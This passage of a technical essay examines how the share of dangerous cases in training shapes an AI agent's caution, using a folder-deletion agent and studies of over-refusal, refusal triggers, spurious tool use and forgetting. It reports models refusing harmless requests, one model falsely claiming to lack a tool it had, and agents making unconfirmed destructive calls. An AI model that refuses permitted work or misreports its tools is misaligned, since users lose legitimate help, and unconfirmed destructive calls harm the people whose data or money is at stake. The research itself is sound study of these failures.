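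When the surrounding software enforces a check, the check runs regardless of how the training mix has shaped the model. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) also takes the judgement away from the model, using fixed rules to allow or refuse each action before it runs. These rules sometimes refuse a valid action, but the agent can recover from that more easily than from deleting the only copy of some data.

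## Too little capacity: when the network cannot keep states apart

An agent can have the decisive fact in its observation and still act as if the fact were missing, because its network must turn that fact into a different action. Suppose the folder agent receives the "no backup exists" flag, but a single parameter sets its probability of deleting, whatever the flag shows. Call that probability z. If a share p of folders are only copies, the average reward is

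(1 − p) × z × 1 + p × z × (−20) = z(1 − 21p)

The best z is 1 when p is below 1/21, or about 4.8%, and 0 when p is above it. An agent without a flag has the same threshold. Raising p from 1% to 50% therefore changes this network's best policy from deleting every folder to deleting none, even though the network receives the flag as input.

A network's capacity is the number of distinctions between states that it can represent and learn in the training it gets. The single-parameter network can make none, and a more realistic network can make only some of those it needs.

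### Which errors a limited network makes

Suppose the agent sees each folder's age. New folders hold work in progress and old folders hold archives, and neither kind has a backup. Folders in between are redundant. The right rule is to delete only the folders between two age cut-offs, but the network can apply only one cut-off and delete the folders on one side of it, or else delete everything or nothing.

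| New, middling and old folders in training | Best rule with one cut-off | Average reward in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9%, 99%, 0.1% (as in deployment) | delete all but the new | 0.97 |
| 0.9%, 96.1%, 3% | delete all but the old | 0.81 |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | leave everything | 0 |

A network with two cut-offs would earn 0.99 after training on any of these mixes. The limited network has to make mistakes on some states, and the training mix determines which ones. When trained at the deployment shares, it destroys the archives because they are rarest. When archives are raised to 3% of training, it protects them and destroys new work instead.

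That switch is a loss under the rewards as written. But if losing an archive does more than 180 units of harm, rather than the 20 in the reward, protecting archives is the better compromise. Enrichment can then make a limited network use its capacity where the developer most wants it.

Enrichment is more clearly useful when training copies correct actions instead of using rewards. Copying usually counts every mistake equally, so a single-parameter network would delete folders as long as only copies made up less than half the mix, because deleting would be right more often than not. Repeating each only copy 20 times would bring this threshold back to 1/21.

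Li, Bulitko and Greiner (2007), in *Focus of Attention in Reinforcement Learning*, show that judging a policy by how many mistakes it makes can be badly misleading. In their example, a buyer chooses a car's engine condition, then its size, then its colour, and resells it. A good engine adds 1,000 to the resale reward, and the other choices add at most 30. There are seven states, one for each point at which the buyer might have to choose. One policy makes the right choice in six of them (86%) but picks the poor engine, and it earns 30. Another makes the right choice only in the engine state, one of the seven (14%), and earns 1,000.

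They prove that a policy's shortfall is how often it visits a state times the reward it loses there, summed over the states where it errs. They also prove that a learner that ignores how much reward each error loses can have an arbitrarily small error rate and still come arbitrarily close to their upper limit on lost reward. Reinforcement learning on rewards already accounts for both visit frequency and lost reward, so training on the deployment mix gives the best compromise, as long as the rewards are right and training is long enough.

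### The classical rule for reweighting

Covariate shift means that inputs occur at different rates in training and in use, but the right answer to each input stays the same. Oversampling a visible danger is an example. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) studies misspecified models, which cannot represent the truth. As the data grow, the best weight for each training example in such a model becomes the frequency of its input in use divided by its frequency in training.

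Importance sampling applies the same correction to a raised hazard rate. For the single-parameter network trained at 50%, the correction brings the value of deleting everything back to 0.79, so the network deletes again. Without weights, training produces the model that best fits the training mix. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) points out that this model can be very different from the one that performs best in use.

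If the model can represent the truth, weighting the training examples is unnecessary and can slow learning. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that for a large class of such problems, ordinary unweighted training reaches the best error rate any method could guarantee, while weighted training needs more data. Weighting becomes useful under misspecification, when the model cannot represent the truth, and the paper proves it optimal in certain worst cases of this kind.

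### Networks large enough to fit every example

Modern neural networks can often fit every example in their training set, so the classical rule suggests that weights should matter little to them. Byrd and Lipton (2019) tested this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, using 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs. They weighted mistakes on the two classes at 17 different ratios, from 256:1 to 1:256, and trained each network for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

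Early in training, the weights clearly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs, but after many epochs this number no longer had a clear relation to the weights. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of networks trained with the same weights from different random starting points. These figures aren't quite comparable, because each of the 17 models was a majority vote over nine networks, which removes some of the random disagreement. Even so, models whose weights varied by a factor of up to 65,536 agreed about as much as networks that differed only in their random starting points.

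The reason lies in how classifiers train. Once a network labels every training example correctly, it can still reduce its loss by making its outputs more extreme, so the outputs keep growing. Let m be the margin, meaning how far an example's output is on the correct side of the boundary. The example's loss is then roughly exp(−m), and a weight w changes it to

w × exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w))

Giving an example a weight of 256 has the same effect as moving it 5.5 units closer to the boundary. That shift is large when margins are around 5 and very small when they are around 500. The examples nearest the boundary dominate the loss, and their positions determine where the boundary ends up.

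Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that a linear classifier trained on data it can separate perfectly converges to the boundary with the widest margin, whatever the weights. The weights affect only the speed of convergence, which is faster when they favour the examples nearest the boundary. Convergence is slow in any case. The error in their bound shrinks in proportion to one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving the error left after a thousand steps takes a million steps in total.

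When a linear classifier cannot separate all the data, Xu and colleagues split the data into a part it can separate and a part it cannot. The example weights determine a unique solution on the inseparable part and shift the boundary there. Their result for neural networks is narrower. They prove that the margin approaches the same maximum width under any bounded example weights if the network separates the data, has no bias terms and has a penalty on its parameters that shrinks towards zero.

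For an agent, the data are separable if the danger is visible and the network has enough capacity. If observations are ambiguous or the network has too little capacity, some of the data are inseparable, and the training mix sets the boundary for that part. The single-parameter network is the extreme case because it cannot separate its folders at all.

### Memorised noise can hide ambiguity

A network can separate its training examples even when the classes are ambiguous in reality. Byrd and Lipton flipped the labels of 5% of the images in each class, so some cats were labelled "dog". The odds that a cat picture's label is right are then 19 to 1. With a weight above 19 on dogs, an ideal classifier would call every picture a dog. But the weights still barely affected the share of pictures that the networks classified as dogs, because the networks could memorise each flipped label.

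An agent trained repeatedly on a fixed list of tasks could do something similar. The network might memorise that one "thesis_final" folder was redundant and another was not, using details such as dates or file sizes. The base rate in training would then have little effect on how the agent treats those folders, and its behaviour with new ones would depend on what it had memorised. A simulator that generates a new folder for every episode makes memorisation much harder. This is an inference from the classifier results, which did not involve agents.

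### Training length, regularisation and new examples

The weights lose their influence only after long training. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. This typically takes three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights, the share of each answer in the model's predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. In every experiment, the boundary started to settle long after the network had labelled all its training examples correctly. A developer who stops training at the usual point may therefore see a strong effect of the mix, even on data that the network could separate.

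Limiting the growth of the outputs can also preserve the effect of the weights. L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squares of the parameters, restored some of it. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and doesn't penalise large outputs, did not. A deeper network with batch normalisation, which rescales the values passing between layers, still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs, but the response vanished without the normalisation. Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain this, because the normalised networks also produced large outputs.

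When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the images in one class, the networks labelled more test images as the other, larger class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. Each additional image gives the network a new point in the class to fit, whereas a heavier weight only repeats a point it has already fitted.

Replaying old examples of folders that are the only copy is close to reweighting them, so a large network may end up with much the same policy as it would without the replay. Generating new examples gives the network more cases to generalise from, which is more likely to change how the agent treats folders it has never seen, though the change could be good or bad.

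In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated parts of the work on a small scale, with three random seeds for the image experiments. The effect of the weights on classifying cat and dog images faded by about epoch 230. On points arranged in two interlocking crescents, a linear classifier, which cannot separate the crescents, still favoured the class with the larger weight after 10,000 epochs, while a small neural network separated them under any weighting.

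Vo's results differ from the earlier ones in one respect. L2 regularisation restored some influence to the weights when the classes were balanced, but it didn't help correct for a training set with too few cats or too few dogs. In a further test, where the mix of animals within a class changed, all three methods scored about 50% on a two-way choice. They had learned nothing that carried over to new images, so that test provides little evidence about weighting.

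### What carries over from classifiers to agents

Byrd and Lipton list off-policy reinforcement learning among the fields their finding affects, but they tested only classifiers. The mathematics is similar for a simple agent. In the folder task with the flag, the reward lost to errors on each kind of folder is that kind's share times the reward gap times the probability of the wrong action. As the agent becomes more certain, that probability shrinks exponentially with the network's output, as the classifier's loss does. So if the network can separate the two kinds of folder, raising the share of only copies from 1% to 50% should matter less the longer training runs.

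Several features of real training weaken that conclusion. The reference penalty common in language-model training and the bonus that other methods add for keeping actions random both stop the outputs from growing, much as L2 regularisation does. Under a reference penalty, the sampling mix still cancels when the policy is a table, but it may not when a network shares parameters between situations. Training runs also tend to stop well before 1,000 epochs. Algorithms that learn action values have to fit numbers, so they have no boundary that stays fixed once every example is on the right side of it. A network too small to fit all the values will fit the common ones best.

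The last difference is that an agent's actions determine much of its later training data. An agent that learns to avoid danger stops encountering it, whereas a classifier still gets the same cat pictures after it learns to recognise cats.

### Driving agents trained on hard scenarios

Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues at the self-driving-car company Waymo tested enrichment on a realistic task in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (2022). They had over 14,000 hours of recorded driving, cut into more than five million ten-second segments. In about half of a random sample, the recording car was the only road user moving. They trained a model to predict how likely a segment was to lead to a collision or near miss in simulation, sorted the segments into ten equal groups by that score, and sampled the higher-scoring groups more often.

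The agents learned by imitation, partly by copying recorded actions and partly by learning to drive so that a second network could not distinguish their driving from the recordings. They received no reward for avoiding collisions. The table gives results on 20,000 ordinary segments, averaged over ten training runs. A failure means colliding, leaving the road or leaving the route.

| Training data | Share from the hardest tenth | Collisions | All failures | Progress relative to the recorded driver |
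|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10% | 1.46% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random tenth | 10% | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest tenth | 0% | 4.15% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest tenth | 100% | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| Fixed tilt towards hard segments | 57% | 1.17% | 3.07% | 80.7% |
| Tilt that grows during training | 10%, rising to about 35% | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80.5% |

Ten times as much ordinary data made no significant difference, but a larger share of hard segments reduced collisions by 14% to 20% compared with training on everything. The reduction in all failures is less certain, since even for the growing tilt, the best of the three, it is a little under two standard errors.

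The two agents trained with the strongest tilt toward hard segments did no better on the easier segments than the agent trained on a random tenth of the data, and sometimes did worse. They were especially likely to leave the road or the route there. Bronstein and colleagues attribute this to easy segments becoming too rare in training. A tabular agent with enough practice in every state would not have to do worse on easy segments to do better on hard ones, because the other road users are mostly visible to it and it could tell the situations apart. But the agent trained only on the hardest tenth saw no easy segments, so its weaker results there may come from missing coverage rather than a lack of capacity.

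The table also doesn't show that enrichment made the cars over-cautious. They made slightly less progress, which could mean they drove more slowly, but the study didn't separate slower driving from poorer route-following. The growing tilt suggests a practical compromise, in which the agent starts on the natural mix and the hard cases take up more of its training later.

### Forgetting a danger that the agent has learned to avoid

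A network with enough capacity for a distinction can still lose it. Suppose the folder agent's tendency to delete is b for redundant folders, where the flag is down, and b + c for only copies, where it is up. A standard S-shaped curve turns that number into a probability. With b = 3 and c = −8, the agent deletes 95% of redundant folders and 0.7% of only copies. If training then continues with redundant folders alone, each update makes deletion more likely by raising b, and nothing adjusts c. After about 13,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.01, the agent deletes 4.7% of only copies. A table would have stayed at 0.7%. If only copies make up 1% of the training mix, the rate at which the agent deletes them peaks at about 2% and then falls.

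In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton et al. (2016) found this kind of forgetting in a game they designed to be easy. A player walks along a hill and earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes past the top. The best policy is to climb to a certain point and turn back. A deep Q-network, which estimates action values with a neural network, quickly learned to avoid the edge. With further training, it came to always walk uphill and fall off. The same algorithm kept failing at a constant rate in Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart.

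They blame the training data. An agent that avoids the edge stops producing examples of falling, and the old examples drop out of the data it learns from. A larger penalty for falling doesn't help, because there are no examples left to apply it to.

*Trial without Error* (2017) reports similar behaviour in the video game Pong. After an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking an action defined as catastrophic kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. When a version of the agent was blocked from carrying out such actions, its rate of attempts fell only when the researchers set the learning rate to zero. Making the agent always choose its most probable action did not reduce the rate, so the policy's randomness was not the cause.

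Lipton and colleagues' remedy is to oversample dangerous states heavily, but in the training data of a separate network. They store the states that came shortly before each catastrophe and train this network, the fear model, to predict whether a catastrophe is near. Half of its training examples are dangerous states, however rare those are in play. They then subtract the fear model's prediction, multiplied by a constant, from the agent's learning target. In the hill game, every agent trained this way stopped falling within 14 runs.

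The 50% share can make a state that only sometimes leads to a catastrophe look more dangerous to the fear model than it is, as in the base-rate calculations for folder names. Lipton and colleagues prove that if the fear model is accurate and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most the constant times the probability that the best policy enters a dangerous state. So the method suits dangers that a good agent would rarely go near, but an agent whose useful work takes it close to them could lose a lot of reward.

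They also tried the simpler remedy of sampling catastrophic states more often when updating the agent itself, but this did no better than the ordinary algorithm. They concluded that the agent needs a warning about the states leading up to a catastrophe. In Cart-Pole, a fear model that reacted only five moves before a fall was too late to help, and runs were more successful when the model gave a graded warning earlier.

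## Shared features in language models: caution spreading to harmless look-alikes

Extra training on dangerous prompts can make a large language model refuse harmless ones, even though the model has spare capacity and the wording of a prompt is often enough to tell whether a request is harmful. The same parameters produce every answer, so an update that teaches the model to refuse one prompt also changes its answers to other prompts, especially those it processes in a similar way.

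### How an update on one prompt moves another

Let f(x) be the model's tendency to refuse prompt x, a number that it converts into a probability. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how much that tendency would change if each parameter rose slightly. A training step on x moves the parameters along this gradient, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η and on g(x), the strength of the push towards refusal. To a first approximation, the tendency to refuse another prompt x′ then changes by

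change in f(x′) ≈ η g(x) ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)

The last part is the inner product of the two gradients, found by multiplying them parameter by parameter and adding up the results. It is large when both prompts depend on the same parameters in the same way. In a table, no two states share a parameter, so the inner product is zero and an update on one state doesn't change the others. In a network with a single parameter, an update on one state moves every other state just as far. Language models fall in between. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this formula to the first word of a model's answer, which largely decides whether the answer is a refusal.

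In the two-parameter folder network, the tendency to delete is b for redundant folders and b + c for only copies, so the network can represent the right rule exactly. The gradients of these tendencies with respect to (b, c) are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their inner product is 1, and the inner product of the second with itself is 2, so an update on an only copy changes the tendency to delete redundant folders half as much as the tendency to delete only copies.

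Suppose the network starts with a 50% chance of deleting any folder, half of its training cases are folders with no other copy, and the learning rate is 0.01. Its chance of deleting a redundant folder falls to about 9% over the first 1,800 updates and doesn't return to 50% until about update 7,700. If the policy were stored in a table instead, that chance would rise from the start. The best policy is the same in both cases, and the network eventually approaches it, but a run that stopped after 2,000 updates would produce an agent that declines nine in ten safe deletions.

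The size of this dip depends on the training mix, because the two pushes on the shared number b cancel at the start only when about 1 case in 21 is an only copy. It also depends on how clearly the network represents the flag. If the flag counted three times as strongly, the gradient for an only copy would be (1, 3), each update on an only copy would move redundant folders a tenth as far as it moves only copies, and the dip at the 50% share would stop at about 42%.

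Recklessness spreads the same way. When folders that are the only copy make up 1% of training, the same network at first becomes more likely to delete them, because the many updates on redundant folders raise b. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that the one-step influence between two prompts is symmetric. Teaching a model to answer a harmless look-alike should therefore make it somewhat more likely to answer the harmful original.

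The pattern of influence seems to change little during fine-tuning. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the table of inner products between prompts grows or shrinks but keeps a cosine similarity above 0.99 to its starting state, where 1 means the two tables are exactly proportional. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also found that the similarity between two inputs stays fairly stable through training. A developer could therefore estimate in advance which harmless prompts a batch of dangerous ones will affect, although the exact calculation is too large for models with billions of parameters, and Lu and colleagues had to approximate it.

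### How this differs from real ambiguity

When a folder's name leaves its status unclear, leaving the folder alone can be the best policy for the training mix, and more training reinforces that policy. By contrast, when caution spreads through shared parameters, the prompt contains the information needed to tell that a request is harmless, but the model fails to act on it. Refusing harmless look-alikes then lowers reward in training as well, provided that training includes some.

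Often it includes none. The network then extrapolates to the missing harmless cases from the dangerous ones it has practised.

Models can retain information about whether a request is harmful without acting on it. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) shows this for the opposite error, complying with harmful requests. After harmful fine-tuning had weakened refusal in three code models, a linear classifier reading their late layers still ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 97% of the time. Each model had its own newly trained classifier, so the result shows that the information was still present but not that the original refusal mechanism had survived. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with access to tools also kept substantial information about harm but applied a different threshold for refusing.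 Much of the change appeared as soon as a tool was available, before any instruction to use it.

Lu and colleagues found that classifiers using a model's internal features did poorly at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones that seem harmful. A request to "kill a Python process" is clear to a programmer, but a small model may represent it only slightly differently from a threat. In such cases, whether the request is ambiguous to the model or the model fails to use information it has is a matter of degree.

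### Refusal triggers

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies which parts of a harmful prompt teach a model to refuse. It defines a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful training prompt after removing everything that signals harmful intent. For example, the trigger for a prompt about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents is a question about how to get into the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally and securely.

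The researchers used GPT-4o to extract the triggers. It listed the harmless events in each harmful prompt, then rewrote the prompt with as few changes as possible to leave only those events. The researchers then gave the rewritten prompt to GPT-4o and repeated the extraction if it did not answer.

Next they fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that had lost its safety training and refused 4% of the triggers. After fine-tuning on harmful prompts alone, it refused all of the triggers and 96% of loose paraphrases that dropped several details. With a weight of 0.2 on the harmful prompts and the rest on harmless ones, it refused 71% of the triggers and 45% of the loose paraphrases. The model therefore refused less often as prompts moved further from the harmful originals, as the gradient formula predicts. In a separate test with Llama 2, the ordinary requests the model refused were closer to the triggers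 in its internal features than the ones it answered.

Xue and colleagues then paired the triggers with helpful answers and used them as harmless training examples. They compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 instructions from Alpaca, a general-purpose dataset. The table gives results for the Llama 3 model after supervised fine-tuning, which copies example answers, and after reinforcement learning, whose reward came from a rule-based check of whether each response was harmful.

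| Share of prompts | Before safety training | Fine-tuning, generic examples | Fine-tuning, matched examples | RL, generic examples | RL, matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests refused (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% | 7% | 4% |
| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless look-alikes refused (JailbreakBench) | 10% | 96% | 56% | 67% | 18% |
| Harmless look-alikes refused (OR-Bench, hard set) | 17% | 100% | 59% | 98% | 57% |
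| Harmful requests not refused (SorryBench) | 86% | 1% | 8% | 8% | 25% |

The 248 matched examples reduced over-refusal more than a set of generic instructions almost 90 times larger. Generic instructions share few features with harmful prompts, so training on them does little to reverse the caution the model learned from refusing those prompts. The matched examples are harmless but share nearly all the features of harmful prompts except the intent, so the model can fit both only by using intent to tell them apart.

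The spread of caution is clearest in the reinforcement-learning columns. With generic examples, the model still answered maths problems and ordinary requests but refused nearly every hard, harmless look-alike. A developer who tested it only on ordinary requests would have seen almost no change.

The matched examples also weakened the model's refusal of harmful requests, as one would expect by symmetry. After reinforcement learning, the share of SorryBench requests that the model failed to refuse rose from 8% to 25%. The paper's text states that over-refusal fell below its starting level after fine-tuning, but its results show it still above that level on every harmless test for this model. The baseline was also extreme, refusing 96% of school maths problems after training on 22,000 answered instructions, so the gap might be smaller under a better-balanced recipe. Keyword matching identified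 the refusals, so the figures miss evasive answers that don't use the usual phrases.

### Separating look-alikes before safety training

Lu and colleagues tracked refusals while fine-tuning three models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 20,000 Alpaca instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless look-alikes rose together. By the end, the models refused more than 20% of the look-alikes, although harmful prompts made up less than 5% of the data.

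For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, they also tracked the total probability of a fixed list of refusal phrases. That probability reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training on a prompt asking the model to describe how a hurricane forms. The average over 300 ordinary prompts also rose sharply. The model usually still answered such prompts, so a count of refusals would miss most of the change.

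The inner products between harmful prompts and look-alikes were high from the start and stayed roughly constant, so ordinary fine-tuning did not teach the model to treat them more differently. Lu and colleagues therefore added a contrastive learning stage before safety training. Using 500 harmful prompts and 250 look-alikes, it trains the model's early and middle layers to pull each group together and push the two groups apart. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this lowers an upper limit on the inner product between the groups, and they measured a substantial fall in the inner product itself.

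Safety training then used the same data as before. The table shows how often each model complied with 1,319 harmless look-alikes from OR-Bench, a test set not used in training. The figures in brackets are the share of responses to harmful prompts that a safety classifier judged safe.

| Model | Safety training alone | Look-alikes added to the training data | Contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
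| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% (72%) | 69% (77%) | 83% (81%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% (95%) | 53% (95%) | 71% (94%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% (93%) | 59% (91%) | 85% (91%) |

The contrastive stage raised compliance in all three models with almost no loss of safety. It slightly lowered their scores on several knowledge tests, and an AI judge preferred the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models' answers less often than those of the ordinary versions.

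The middle column casts doubt on the idea that a few look-alikes are enough. When Lu and colleagues added look-alikes directly to the training data, compliance rose in only one of the three models. Their look-alikes came from XSTest, a hand-written set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, while their harmful prompts came from an unrelated dataset. The harmless examples used by Xue and colleagues were edited copies of the prompts that taught refusal. This closer match may explain why they worked better, though neither group tested that explanation.

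An older result on XSTest looks more encouraging. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) describes training a model to break off a harmful answer at any point. Llama 3 70B trained this way refused 64.0% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 18.8% after ordinary safety training. Adding 200 XSTest prompts to the training data lowered the refusal rate to 18.0%, but raised the average success rate of six attacks from 8.8% to 13.2%. Refusals were tested on the remaining prompts of the same small benchmark, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement extends to other kinds of harmless look-alikes.

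Choosing look-alikes by the model's own behaviour can leave out the hardest ones. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from harmless prompts written in the style of an attack, such as role-play. It samples four of the model's answers to each prompt and keeps the prompt if at least one is not a refusal, using that answer as the training target. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this kept 91% of the prompts. The model refused the other 9% all four times, so caution had probably spread furthest to those prompts.

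### Tool choices tied to surface cues

Agents can also tie their choice of tool to surface features of a prompt. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from running Python code. In each run they attached an irrelevant cue to every factual question, such as a line naming a web index as the source. They then gave the agent maths problems with and without the cue.

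The agent searched the web on 40.1% of school maths problems with the web-index line and 0.9% without it, so this cue added 39.2 percentage points. Across three cues and two sets of maths problems, the increase ranged from 7.7 to 39.2 points. The agent could tell that these were maths problems, since it almost never searched on the same ones without the cue.

Cues that suggested code, attached to the maths problems in training, had no comparable effect on factual questions. During training, the agent's accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly changed on maths, so it had not learned a reliable habit of using Python that a cue could trigger. When the researchers put the code-like cues on factual questions instead, searches on maths problems rose by at most 3.5 points. The strong effect therefore needed both a tool that the agent had learned to use and a cue whose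 meaning suited that tool.

Yang and colleagues also varied how often the cue went with search in training, using an instruction about answer format as the cue.

| Share of cued training examples that were search questions | Extra searches on harder maths problems | Extra searches on school maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
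| 70% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| 60% | 1.4 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |

The effect was still strong at 80% but was gone at 70%. These results come from one cue and one 30-step training run per setting, so the position of the threshold is uncertain.

The reward also let the habit persist, because it depended only on the final answer and a pointless search lost nothing if the agent still answered correctly. When the researchers subtracted 0.5 for each tool call that an AI judge considered unnecessary, the extra searches fell to between 0 and 0.3 points, and accuracy held up. Refusing a harmless task, by contrast, usually loses reward. That should weaken a false association between a cue and danger, but only if the training mix includes harmless tasks with that cue.

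Any regularity in how a developer produces dangerous episodes could serve as such a cue. Suppose a script generates 5,000 folders, each the only copy of its contents, and all of them share a date format that appears nowhere else. The developer would need to add about 2,100 redundant folders in the same format to bring the share of only copies among folders with that format down to 70%. Adding 100,000 redundant folders in other formats would leave that share at 100%.

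### Confirmation habits tied to tool names

Caution can also spread less than it should. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, trained small models as office assistants with 18 tools for contacts, calendars, email and tasks. The models had to ask for confirmation before any action they could not undo, such as deleting an event or sending an email. Training used supervised fine-tuning on a mix of correct examples and public examples of tool use.

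On new tasks with the office tools, the trained models almost always sought confirmation before making destructive calls. Qwen3-4B made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 tasks before training and none after. The researchers then tested the models in an online shop with 17 tools that never appeared in training. The same written rule about confirmation applied there, and the irreversible actions were paying, cancelling and refunding.

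| Model | Shop tasks completed before training | Shop tasks completed after training | Unconfirmed destructive calls before | Unconfirmed destructive calls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 83% | 7 | 24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13% | 54% | 1 | 45 |
| Phi-4-mini | 14% | 40% | 2 | 6 |
| Falcon3-3B | 8% | 35% | 2 | 39 |

The counts cover 547 tasks. The three smaller models completed few tasks before training, which partly explains their low initial counts. Qwen3-4B already completed most of them, so the increase in its count from 7 to 24 is better evidence that training weakened caution with unfamiliar tools.

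Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had tied the habit to tool names, because it never received the labels marking a tool as destructive. They tested this by writing the labels into the tool descriptions and renaming the office tools in a third of the office examples. Unconfirmed calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19, which was not significant, although the share of purchases that followed a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%. Names may therefore be part of the cause, but the test does not show that they are the whole cause.

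The same experiments also produced over-caution. In the first version of the training data, 1,751 of 20,977 examples contained stock refusals, such as claiming not to have a suitable tool. The researchers gave the resulting model 400 simple requests from a public benchmark, each with one tool available. It made no tool call on 374 of them, while the original model made a call on all 400. In 255 of those 374 cases, it claimed to lack the tool it had been given. It still scored 99% on the office tasks, so the developers' own test did not reveal the problem.

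Removing the examples with stock refusals and limiting other examples that began without a tool call fixed this completely. But the resulting model became too willing to act. It declined only 180 of 240 requests that none of its tools could serve, while the original model declined 213.

The researchers then tried two ways of teaching the model to decline. Removing the necessary tool from 10% of the office tasks made it no better at declining requests for which its tools were merely unsuitable. When they instead added 1,500 examples in which the available tool matched the topic but not the request, the model declined 215 of the 240 requests. But it also skipped confirmation more often in the shop, making 64 unconfirmed destructive calls, apparently as a side effect of learning when a tool fits.

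Written refusals don't reliably carry over to actions either. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that in about a third of harmful search calls, the model also refused in words in the same turn. The researchers then fine-tuned models on written refusals, with no tool calls in the data. In three combinations of model and recipe, the refusals carried over to tool calls and the models still served harmless requests. But in other runs, Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling tools even for harmless requests. This was a pilot with one run per setting.

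### Appearance against share

These experiments suggest that what the extra dangerous cases look like, and which harmless cases accompany them, can matter more than their share of the training data. The most direct support comes from comparisons that kept the amount of dangerous training data fixed. When Lu and colleagues added the contrastive stage without changing the safety-training data, Qwen2.5-7B's compliance with harmless look-alikes rose from 34% to 71%. When Xue and colleagues replaced their matched examples with paraphrases that could drop one detail, refusals of ordinary requests after fine-tuning rose from 21% to 55%, close to the 57% with generic examples.

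In the experiment on cues, the share of search questions still mattered, but only among the examples that carried the cue, which makes it a local version of the base rate. The ratio of five harmful safety tasks to one harmless task in Beam's training is therefore informative only if the harmless tasks resemble the harmful ones.

None of these studies varied both appearance and share in the same experiment, so they don't show which generally matters more. Most trained models with 8 billion parameters or fewer on supervised examples of refusal. Only Xue and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs come close to oversampling danger while training with a reward, and the dangers there were harmful requests, not hazards in an agent's surroundings.

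The developer of the folder agent can pair each only copy with a harmless folder that has the same kind of name, date and request but does have a backup. The network can then tell the two apart only by whether a backup exists. Equal numbers of each may not be enough, because a mistake on an only copy pushes the shared parameters 20 times as hard as a mistake on its harmless match. The developer would also need to vary the names of the deletion tools and test the agent with tools it has never used.

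## Testing which cause is at work in a trained agent

An agent may turn down too much harmless work for any of the reasons covered so far, and each needs a different fix. A developer can tell many of them apart by training the same agent with different shares of dangerous situations, such as 1%, 10% and 50%, and comparing how often each version stops on the same test cases. Comparing stages of a single training recipe, as Reflection did for Beam, can't do this because the share stays the same.

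The test set needs clearly safe, clearly dangerous and ambiguous cases. For the folder agent, the clearly safe cases are redundant folders with the flag down, and the clearly dangerous cases are folders that are the only copy, with the flag up. The ambiguous cases are folders whose flag is missing, so the agent has only the name to go on. Some training episodes must also lack the flag, so that the agent doesn't first encounter a missing flag in the test. All three training runs use the same rewards, network and number of updates. Each test case runs in its own session, because an agent with memory could otherwise infer from earlier cases that danger is common in the test.

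The table shows how often a fully trained agent should leave each folder alone if it stores a separate entry for every observation.

| Test folder | Trained at 1% | Trained at 10% | Trained at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag down (clearly safe) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No flag, likelihood ratio of name 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| No flag, likelihood ratio of name 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| No flag, likelihood ratio of name 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
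| Flag up (clearly dangerous) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The agent's behavior shifts only on ambiguous folders, and only on those whose evidence falls within the flip band. An ambiguous group made up entirely of suspicious names would show no shift, so the group should cover a range of evidence. If the agent can check for a backup at a small loss of reward, all three versions will check the folders with uninformative names, and the shift will not appear in the stopping rate. The developer should either disable these checks for the ambiguous group or count them along with stops.

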